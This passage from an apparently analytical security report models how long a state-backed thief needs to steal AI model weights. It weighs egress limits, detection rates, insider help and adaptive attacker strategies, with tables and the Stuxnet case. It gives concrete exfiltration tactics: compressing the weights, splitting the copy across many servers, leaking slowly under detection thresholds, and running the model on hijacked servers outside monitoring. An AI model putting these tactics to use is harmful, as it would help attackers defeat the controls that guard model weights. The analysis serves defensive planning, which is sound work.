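These results give several possible copying times for the running example. Suppose the thief wants the 3.6 TB model and can shrink it by a factor of 16, to 225 GB. In the third row below, he copies the full 0.5% of 1,000 GB a day, or 5 GB. In the fourth, he copies at the unnoticed leak rate of 0.030 bits per token, or about 0.85 GB a day at the same volume of traffic.

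The table assumes that the company might notice the attacker at any time from day 0 and responds as soon as it does. The two detection rates correspond to Mandiant's median dwell times for all cases and for espionage cases.

| Copying | Days | Chance of success, rate 0.05 | Chance of success, rate 0.0057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 100 GB a day | 36 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| 16 times smaller, 100 GB a day | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
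| The same, within the verification bound | 45 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| The same, at the unnoticed leak rate | 266 | One in a million | 0.20 |

At the higher detection rate, shrinking the copy raises the thief's chance of success from 0.09 to 0.50, but verification cancels that gain. An intruder as hard to find as Mandiant's spies still has a 72% chance of success when copying takes 45 days. Only the slowest leak makes failure likely, and a patient state might accept those odds. Extrapolating both rates to nine months is also a guess, because they may not stay constant that long.

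The example's invented costs fit published prices better than one might expect. RAND reports that a flaw unknown to the software's maker sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so the example's $250,000 for the exploit is within the range. It also reports that a service that sends deceptive emails and can defeat some two-step logins costs $400 a month, so the example's $30,000 for stolen credentials looks high for an ordinary company, though a well-guarded one may need more than a mass mailing.

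### When a limit stops helping

If the company can notice the thief only while he is copying, an egress limit is useless once the response takes as long as the copying, which happens when the response time reaches

r = size of the smallest useful copy / permitted outflow per day

At a limit of 100 GB a day, copying out 225 GB takes 54 hours. The limit doesn't help a security team that needs a three-day weekend to react, because the transfer would finish first. A company that used the full 3.6 TB in the calculation would think it had 36 days to respond.

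If the company can detect the thief before copying starts, even a short copying time helps a little, because the company has longer to respond to any alarm raised before then. With a response time of five days and a detection rate of 0.05 from day 0, the thief succeeds with probability 0.69 if copying is instant and 0.63 if it takes 2.3 days.

Being just under the threshold isn't enough, however. The next table shows the egress limit that would keep the thief's chance of success to 10% if the response takes two days and the company can detect him only while he is copying the weights.

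| Average time to notice the copying | Copying time needed | Limit for 3.6 TB | Limit for 225 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 48 days | 75 GB a day | 4.7 GB a day |
| 1 day | 4.3 days | 840 GB a day | 52 GB a day |
| 1 hour | 2.1 days | 1,700 GB a day | 107 GB a day |

Noticing the copying within a day instead of 20 lets the company send out eleven times as much data for the same protection. Noticing it within an hour instead of a day only doubles the limit, because the two-day response then makes up most of the time the copying needs to take. After that, the company gains more from responding faster. If it noticed the copying within an hour on average and could cut off the servers automatically within an hour of the alarm, the limit for 225 GB could be about 1,600 GB a day.

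### Many machines

A limit on how much data each server may send is much weaker than a limit on the whole building. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If each server may send 100 GB a day, one server needs 36 days to send 3.6 TB, but 10,000 servers need about five minutes, which is too short for any team of people to respond.

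If each machine has its own alarm with the same detection rate, splitting the copy across n machines multiplies the total detection rate by n but cuts the copying time to 1/n, so the thief is just as likely to set off an alarm. Splitting helps him only if the response takes time, because he is then more likely to finish before it stops him. In the running example, with detection only during copying at a rate of 0.05 per machine per day and a two-day response, he succeeds with probability 0.67 from one machine, 0.74 from two, and 1 from five or more.

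If the limit covers all data leaving the building, using more machines doesn't shorten the copying, but it can still spread the evidence across more streams. Rinberg and colleagues note that no single way of pooling suspicious tokens suits every attack, since a thief might leak data through one machine or a little through every customer's answers. If the October monitor can detect the leak and each stream can carry 120 bytes before an alarm, stealing 225 GB would take nearly two billion separately monitored streams.

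### Carrying the weights out

None of these calculations cover someone who carries the weights out on a drive. Brown and colleagues exclude insiders with physical access, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude the theft of hardware. A drive that holds 3.6 TB fits in a pocket, and copying the weights onto it can take hours instead of weeks. In the attack tree, the copying step becomes an OR gate over "send it over the network" and "carry it out", and an egress limit slows only the network option.

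Suppose the thief could instead recruit somebody who works in the data centre, which takes 40 days on average (another invented figure), and that this person then carries the weights out almost at once. With a detection rate of 0.05 from day 0 and an immediate response, this route succeeds with probability 0.33. The network route in the running example, with its ten days of copying, succeeds with probability 0.34. If the company tightened the egress limit further, the thief would switch to the insider route, and his best chance would stay at 0.33. To lower it, the company would have to spend money on guards and searches.

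Redwood Research considered its proposal a success if the only way left to get the weights out was to physically remove them. It suggested a building with one entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch each other. RAND's higher security levels also ban personal devices near the machines that store weights. These measures do not protect a copy that the developer has given to another organisation to run on its own computers. RAND treats those computers as a separate environment to defend.

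An intruder may not need to copy the weights to use the model. Redwood Research points out that someone who controls the servers could run the model there, without the company's monitoring. It considers this less harmful than losing the weights, and thinks the company would probably find out eventually. An attack tree whose goal is to use the model without its safeguards needs a separate branch for this. That branch includes a foothold and access, but no copying step that an egress limit could slow down.

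## Whether timing models fit patient, adaptive state attackers

The thief in the running example starts on day 0 and works as fast as he can, at rates that never change. An intelligence service may instead break into a network and wait, change its plan when something fails, or recruit an employee who makes every later step easier. Such attacks are also too rare and varied for anyone to measure how long they usually take.

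### Waiting on purpose

When an attacker chooses to wait, the length of his attack is a poor measure of his ability. Suppose the thief who tries both routes gets access to the weights, then waits 60 days for a better model before he copies anything. His attack takes 84 days on average instead of 24. An analyst who fits an exponential distribution to the 84 days would estimate a 0.30 chance that he finishes within 30 days. If he hurried, the chance would be 0.78, and once he has access he needs only the ten days of copying.

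The best reply is to model waiting as a decision. Suppose the new model is worth three times as much to the thief, and the company detects him at a constant rate δ and responds immediately. Waiting 60 days triples the prize but multiplies his chance of staying unseen by e^(−60δ), so it is worthwhile only if δ is below 0.018 per day. He should copy at once if the rate is 0.05, which matches Mandiant's median for all cases, but wait if it is 0.0057, which matches its median for espionage. A long delay can therefore indicate weak detection rather than a slow attacker.

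Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when a state should use an attack tool that may stop working once the victim notices it. Stealth, S, is the probability that the tool still works a year later if the state uses it now, and Persistence, P, is the same probability if the state holds it back. The state uses the tool only in years when the stakes reach some threshold. The value of the tool is then

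V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

where p is the share of years that reach the threshold, G is the average stake in those years, and w discounts later gains (0.9 if a gain next year is worth 90% of one today). Low Stealth, high Persistence and rare but very high stakes all favour waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev offer benchmarks for S and P. Attacks that use a previously unknown flaw last 312 days on average, which gives S = 0.31 if attacks end at a constant rate. Over three years, other people rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws found in two browsers, which gives P of about 0.99. If the yearly stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the best policy under the formula is to use the tool when they are at least 4. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, the best threshold is 16, and the state waits two years on average before its first attack, however skilled it is.

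### Games of timing

The defender can also choose when to act. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password. Either player can pay to take control at any time, but learns who had it only by moving. Suppose the defender changes the password every 30 days. An attacker who learns the schedule can steal the new password just after each change and keep control nearly all the time. If the defender instead changes it at exponentially distributed intervals with the same mean, knowing the date of the last change doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. An attacker who moves every 30 days then has control about 63% of the time. So although the memoryless property is a doubtful description of attackers, a defender can create it on purpose.

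Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, in *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments*, let attackers stockpile flaws. Defenders find and repair each flaw at rate λ, and invest more in security when attackers are discovering more flaws. An attacker has no reason to wait if, for every delay a,

discovery rate after the delay / discovery rate now ≥ e^(−2λa)

If attackers' discoveries halve every year, this holds when flaws survive for less than 2.9 years on average. With the browser benchmark, flaws would survive for decades, so even a 4% yearly fall in discoveries would make stockpiling worthwhile. But Johnson and colleagues also cite research that found rediscovery common in the OpenBSD operating system, so the answer may differ between programs.

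Other researchers treat the choice of when to attack as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone sees opportunities one at a time and must decide when to stop looking for a better one. Krotofil, Cárdenas and colleagues (2014) applied this idea to attacks on industrial plants in *Driving Cyber-Physical Systems to Unsafe Operating Conditions*.

An attacker chooses how hard to work as well as when. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to a level of security and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. If m is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and μ the rate at which he repairs them, attacking doesn't pay once mμ reaches a threshold θ. Below it, the probability of compromise is

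1 − √(mμ/θ)

The level of defence needed to deter an attacker is proportional to the value he places on the target. If a company's defences are just strong enough to deter a criminal, and a state values the target a hundred times as much, the state succeeds with probability 1 − √0.01 = 0.9. An attacker's rate therefore depends on how much he values the target and on what the defender does, so a rate estimated from criminals is a poor guide to a state's rate.

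Games of timing such as FlipIt can in principle model patient, adaptive attackers, but they need inputs that are just as hard to estimate. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) points out that FlipIt relies on detailed prior knowledge of the attacker. Farhang and Grossklags found no earlier research that connected games of timing with the timing of real incidents. The basic FlipIt game also assumes that every move succeeds instantly, so it leaves out the work that a timed attack tree describes. According to *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing*, by Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues, later versions add attacks of random length and resources combined as in AND and OR gates, which brings these games closer to timed attack trees.

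### Changing route after a failure

A fixed rate for stealing credentials implies that a thief who has failed for a month will keep trying the same way. A real thief would probably try something else. Suppose he has a foothold and time for two tries. He can try to persuade an employee to hand over an account, which works half the time, and then use the account to reach the weights, which works nine times in ten. Or he can try an exploit, which works three times in ten and can be repeated.

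| Plan | Chance of reaching the weights |
|---|---|
| Exploit both times | 0.51 |
| Employee, then the account | 0.45 |
| Employee, then the exploit | 0.30 |
| Employee, then the account if he has it and the exploit if he doesn't | 0.60 |

No plan that fixes both tries in advance does better than 0.51. The adaptive thief reaches 0.60 because he learns something useful from the first try. If he learned only that he hadn't reached the weights yet, a fixed plan would work just as well, since he could decide in advance what to do after each failure.

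Whether a model lets the attacker adapt can affect the choice of defences. If training halves the chance that an employee hands over an account, the adaptive thief's chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The best fixed plan succeeds with probability 0.51 with or without the training, so a model that only considers fixed plans would show no benefit.

The reply is to leave the choice of route open and calculate the worst case for the defender. In a Markov decision process, the attacker chooses an action in each state and chance determines the next state. The calculation works backwards from the thief's last try, when his best chance of success is 0.9 with an account and 0.3 without one. Starting with the employee gets him an account half the time, so his overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60, which is better than starting with the exploit.

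*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) gives a fast way to find an adaptive attacker's best strategy on graphs that combine steps in sequence and as alternatives. It assigns each available step a priority number, and the best strategy is always to take the step with the highest number. In one example, the attacker can take a slow, certain route or a quicker first step that opens twenty further steps, each with a 10% chance of success. Starting with the quicker step is best and gives 0.1769, which can be read as the chance of finishing before being detected, if detection happens at a constant rate. If an analyst draws the first step twenty times, once for each branch, the slow route appears best, although it gives only 0.0821.

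An attack's cost also depends on what the attacker can observe. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives the example of two components, each of which stops working only if it has a fault (probability 0.5) and somebody attacks it (cost 10). The attacker needs to disable only one. If he must attack before he knows about the faults, a 0.75 chance of success costs him 20. If he can wait until he knows which components have faults, the same chance costs at most 10, and 7.5 on average.

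A worst-case analysis can also assume that the attacker knows too much. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, therefore calculate separate results for an attacker who knows where the defender has placed sensors, one who has only beliefs about it, and one who knows nothing. Comparing the results shows how much a defender gains by hiding the sensors.

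The worst case covers only what the analyst has put in the model, so it leaves out any attack the analyst hasn't thought of. Tan and colleagues also assume that a step never becomes easier after a failure, which rules out an attacker who improves with practice.

### No population to measure

Engineers can estimate how long a pump lasts by running many pumps of the same design, but nobody has data on many comparable attempts by intelligence services to steal model weights. Security measurement as a whole has a similar problem. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Verendel classified much of the work from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security, including methods taken from reliability theory, and found its validity "strikingly unclear". Researchers had rarely compared their methods with data, and they had borrowed many assumptions from other fields without good evidence that these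 held for security.

Later reviews are nearly as critical. *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021) reports that hardly any security indicators have solid theory or evidence behind them, and that only one method in the reviews it covers was benchmarked in some way against similar methods. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) still cites Verendel's conclusion and does not address the validation of such models.

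In the running example, a company would have to observe about 86 comparable attempts, including any it would normally miss, to check the thief's 0.34 chance of success to within ±0.1. A single theft, or a year without one, is consistent with almost any estimate.

Arnold and colleagues replied in 2014 that their models are for "what if" questions, and that the exponential distribution requires the fewest assumptions for a given mean. The first reply is stronger, provided the model also lets the attacker react to each defence, as the training example shows.

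When only the mean attack time is known, the exponential distribution adds the fewest assumptions, but it can understate the chance of an early success. Suppose stealing credentials takes 20 days on average. An exponential distribution gives about a 5% chance of success within one day. But the mean would also be 20 days if 90% of attackers needed one day and the other 10% needed 191 days, and the chance of success within one day would then be 90%. A defender who knows only the mean can't rule out the second case.

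Others have defended imperfect measurements in general. Shostack + Friends' *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (2010) objects that Verendel's hypothesis is too broad, because nobody can represent "health" correctly with numbers either, yet many aspects of health are worth measuring. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (2021) accepts Verendel's criticism but argues that people who have to make security decisions still need acceptable metrics.

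An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) describes a further difficulty for timing models. An observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that it is secure, so evidence can justify adding a countermeasure but never removing one. Choosing between defences then becomes a subjective comparison of assumptions. A timed tree still has this problem, but it makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them.

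### One cause behind several steps

An employee who helps the thief, or a compromised supplier whose software runs throughout the company, can speed up both the foothold and the access step. The gate formulas don't capture this because they assume the durations are independent.

Suppose half of all thieves have such help and complete both steps five times as fast as in the running example, while the other half take 1.8 times as long. The mean time for the whole theft stays at 24 days. The table compares this model with the original and with one in which each step is independently fast or slow at random. All three models assume that nobody is looking for the thief.

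| Theft finished | Original rates | Fast or slow, separately for each step | Fast or slow, one hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day 11 | 1.1% | 5.9% | 9.2% |
| By day 15 | 18% | 37% | 47% |
| By day 20 | 44% | 56% | 60% |
| By day 30 | 78% | 77% | 75% |
| After day 60 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 5.1% |

The three models give the same mean and almost the same result for day 30, but the hidden cause makes a theft within 11 days eight times as likely as in the original model. It also makes thefts that take a very long time more common. A company that tested its model only against an average time would not notice the difference.

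The defender can also learn from the connection. If an investigator finds that a thief got his foothold within two days, there is an 86% chance that he had help. The expected time to access then drops from four days to 1.7, so the security team has less time than the original model implies.

An analyst who has thought of the hidden cause can answer this objection by making two copies of the Markov chain, one with fast rates and one with slow rates, and starting in either with probability 0.5. Games of timing have included insiders in a similar way, for example in *BG-FlipIn* (2025). The probability of the hidden cause is hard to choose because the company doesn't know which employees, if any, are helping a foreign state. Without a defensible probability, the analyst can report the two cases separately. The thief has finished by day 15 with probability 0.86 if he has help and 0.07 if he doesn't.

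### Stuxnet and other campaigns

Axelrod and Iliev applied their timing model to several real campaigns, including Stuxnet. Stuxnet avoided detection for 17 months while it damaged about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Natanz. It sped some of them up in short bursts and hid the change from the operators. In Arnold and colleagues' attack tree for Stuxnet, the three slowest steps take 30, 30 and 15 days on average.

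These figures are consistent, because the tree estimates how long the attackers need to succeed once, while the 17 months measure how long they went unnoticed. But a sabotage campaign that benefits from each extra month undetected has no single moment of success. The same is true of much espionage, so an analyst shouldn't treat a spy's dwell time as the time needed to reach a goal.

Stuxnet is also a poor example of deliberate waiting. Axelrod and Iliev argue that its four previously unknown exploits gave it low Persistence, which put pressure on the attackers to use it soon. Their own benchmark doesn't support this. If 3–5% of flaws become known in three years, all four would have about a 95% chance of remaining unknown after a year without use. Early use still fits the model, because good Stealth and very high stakes both favour it.

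The Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested that the attackers had prepared it in haste. Axelrod and Iliev attribute the haste to high stakes, since Iran wanted to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred the stakes after the event. A model in which poor Persistence, good Stealth or high stakes can each explain early use is hard to refute with two cases.

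They also describe Chinese military espionage. Vigilant targets often discovered it, but it continued because many other targets hadn't kept up with patches. A model in which the attacker tries again or moves to another victim describes this campaign better than one in which a single detection stops a thief for good or a spy hides patiently for years.

### Limits that don't depend on the attacker's plans

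Some results hold whatever a state attacker does. Waiting can't shorten the time it takes to copy the weights, and neither can changing route as long as the weights leave over the network. An engineer can estimate the minimum copying time without a record of past thefts.

The worst case over all routes in a tree is also a useful bound, but like the interval method for stochastic automata, it relies on given probabilities for individual steps.

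An analyst can bound the probability at an AND gate without assuming that the steps are independent. If two steps finish by day 20 with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.63, independence gives a 0.55 probability that both do. Even if a hidden cause connects the steps, the true value must lie between 0.86 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.49 and 0.63, the smaller of the two probabilities. This range is narrow enough to be useful, but it widens quickly as steps are added. For ten steps with a probability of 0.9 each, independence gives 0.35, and the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

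A point estimate such as "a 34% chance of theft" is much less informative when the attacker is a state. It covers one attempt by a thief who starts on day 0 and follows the modeled plan. The number of attempts a company should expect depends on what the state wants, what other ways it has to get it, and whether it already has access to the network.
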